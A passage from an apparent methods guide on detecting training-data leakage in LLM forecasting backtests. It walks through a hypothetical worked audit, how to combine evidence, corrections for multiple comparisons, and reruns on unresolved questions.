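An auditor must define "negligible" before claiming that leakage is negligible. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) does this for a different comparison, with a margin of 2% of the Brier score in either direction. It uses two tests, one for each side of the margin, and both must succeed. With the same standard deviation of 0.25 and no true difference, an auditor needs about 1,340 independent questions for an 80% chance of showing that two forecasters score within 0.02 of each other. A margin of 2% on a Brier score of 0.20 is 0.004,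 which would require more than 33,000 questions.

### A worked audit

Suppose a developer announces that a model without a search tool scored 0.107 on 400 resolved questions, while the crowd scored 0.16. The auditor obtains the full records. The crowd forecast 20% on every question. The questions cover 40 events, with ten questions per event and a correlation of 0.1 within each event.

Half of the questions resolved before the model's training cutoff. The other half have as-of dates after its release, so its training data can't contain their outcomes or any evidence from after those dates.

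| Group | Model's forecast | Questions | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 70% | 40 | 36 |
| Before the cutoff | 10% | 160 | 4 |
| After the release | 70% | 20 | 9 |
| After the release | 10% | 180 | 31 |

Before looking at the outcomes, the auditor decides to group questions by event and to count a forecast as bold if it differs from the crowd's by at least 30 points. The auditor then looks at the outcomes and finds these results.

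| | Before the cutoff | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd's Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Model's Brier score | 0.05 | 0.164 |
| Gain over the crowd | 0.11 | −0.004 |
| Bold forecasts | 40 | 20 |
| Failures implied by the model's probabilities | 12 | 6 |
| Actual failures | 4 | 11 |

1. **Compare the model with the crowd.** The gain over all 400 questions is 0.053. If the crowd's probabilities had been right, the model should have lost by 0.046. The clustered standard error is 0.012, so the result is about 8 standard errors better than expected. Luck is not a plausible explanation, but better analysis or faulty crowd prices could be.
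2. **Compare the two periods.** The gain falls by 0.114 between them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.061 to 0.167. The crowd did equally well in both, so the later questions were probably not much harder in general. Recency could still explain the fall.
3. **Count the failed bold forecasts.** On the clean questions the model was overconfident, with 11 failures where its probabilities implied 6. On the earlier questions it had only 4 failures instead of 12. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do that well about 0.3% of the time. An overconfident one would do so even less often.
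4. **Subtract a clean control.** An older model from the same developer, trained only on text from before the earliest as-of date, scored 0.19 on the first group and 0.22 on the second. It worsened by 0.03 and the suspect model by 0.114, so the estimated inflation is 0.084. Suppose the clustered standard error is 0.03, which gives an interval of 0.025 to 0.143.
5. **Correct the score.** The inflation affects half of the questions, so it averages 0.042 over all 400. The adjusted score is 0.149, with a range of about 0.12 to 0.18 from the uncertainty in the inflation alone.

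The auditor concludes that leakage probably inflated the scores on the earlier questions and that the records don't support the claim that the model beats the crowd. The adjusted range includes the crowd's 0.16. On the clean questions, the interval for the model's gain is −0.037 to 0.029, which excludes the advertised 0.053.

The size of the correction is accurate only if the older model's knowledge becomes outdated at the same rate as the suspect model's. Without a suitable control, the auditor would stop after the third step and report a suspicious pattern but no adjusted score.

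### Reading the signs together

Different combinations of signs leave different explanations open.

| Pattern | Explanations still open | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Large lead over the crowd only | Leakage through search on both sides of the cutoff, questions that give away their answers, out-of-date crowd prices, real skill | Read the search logs and check when the prices were recorded |
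| Lead, and a fall at the cutoff | Leakage through training, recency, a change in the questions | Subtract a clean control and test false cutoff dates |
| Lead, fall and confident correct forecasts of surprises | Leakage most likely, but also out-of-date prices in the earlier period or one event that settled many questions | Check the successful bold forecasts one by one |
| None | No leakage, leakage too small to detect, harder early questions, forecasts close to the crowd's, a weak model that leakage improved | Report the smallest detectable effect |

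The three signs count as separate pieces of evidence only if they occur independently in clean backtests. In that case, if each sign is ten times as likely with leakage as without it, the three together multiply the odds of leakage by a thousand.

The three signs are not independent evidence of leakage, because the auditor calculates them all from the same forecasts and outcomes. In the worked audit, the 36 successful bold forecasts from before the cutoff account for 93% of the model's total gain over the crowd. Without those questions, its gain before the cutoff would be only 0.013, and the fall after the cutoff would be 0.017. If the market prices recorded for those 36 questions were out of date, all three signs could appear without any leakage.

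Suppose a leaked backtest always shows all three signs, while a clean one shows a large lead 10% of the time. When a clean backtest does show a large lead, each of the other two signs has an independent 50% chance of appearing. The chance of all three in a clean backtest is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, so they are 40 times as likely with leakage as without it. Treating all three signs as independent, with a 10% chance each, would give a factor of 1,000.

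Auditors can learn more from a clean control or a search log than from another calculation on the same table, because either one provides new information. The control's result still isn't fully independent, because it comes from the same questions.

### Choosing a test after seeing the data

An auditor who tries enough dates will find a fall in accuracy. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 12 independent candidate cutoffs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. If the auditor also divides the questions into four subjects, the chance across all 48 tests is 91%. Overlapping periods make real tests less independent, which lowers these figures somewhat.

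False alarms occur in practice. Zhang and Stadie compared DeepSeek-V3.1's backtest forecasts with forecasts the same model had made live. The model's stated cutoff is March 2025, so no abrupt change should appear many months later. But they found significant jumps of 0.045 at November 2025, based on only 12 earlier questions, and −0.039 at March 2026. Someone who searched for the most suspicious date and reported only November would have claimed leakage that the full set of tests doesn't support.

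The best protection is to write down the cutoff, the period on each side of it, the subgroups and the threshold for bold forecasts before seeing any scores. Zhang and Stadie registered their plan in advance and kept a dated file of every departure from it, so readers can see which choices came later.

When several tests are necessary, the auditor should correct for all of them. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies this correction to every comparison a researcher runs, including any they might otherwise leave out of the report.

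Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. Arunkumar and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, whose training data could have included the outcomes, gave worse inflation forecasts than the clean models did (uncorrected p = 0.022). After Holm's correction, the smallest p-value among their inflation comparisons was 0.24.

### Rerunning the model on unresolved questions

Paleka and colleagues call a test on unresolved questions the gold standard. Because the outcomes don't exist yet, leakage can't inflate the score, and this holds without any assumptions about cutoffs, controls or recency.

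To make a rerun convincing, the auditor fixes the model version, the prompts and the number of questions in advance. Over several months, the auditor includes every question that meets a stated rule and records the crowd's forecast at the same moment as the model's. The auditor stores the forecasts in a timestamped archive that neither the auditor nor the developer can alter.

Testing a large claimed gain takes relatively few questions. In the worked audit, the developer advertised a gain of 0.053. Assuming the same variation and clustering as in the clean questions, a rerun would need about 160 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. Detecting a gain of 0.02 would take about seven times as many.

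A rerun tests whether the model can beat the crowd on events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, which is what matters to anyone who wants to use it. A disappointing result doesn't measure how much leakage inflated the original score, and neither did the failed retest of the supposedly superhuman system from 2024.
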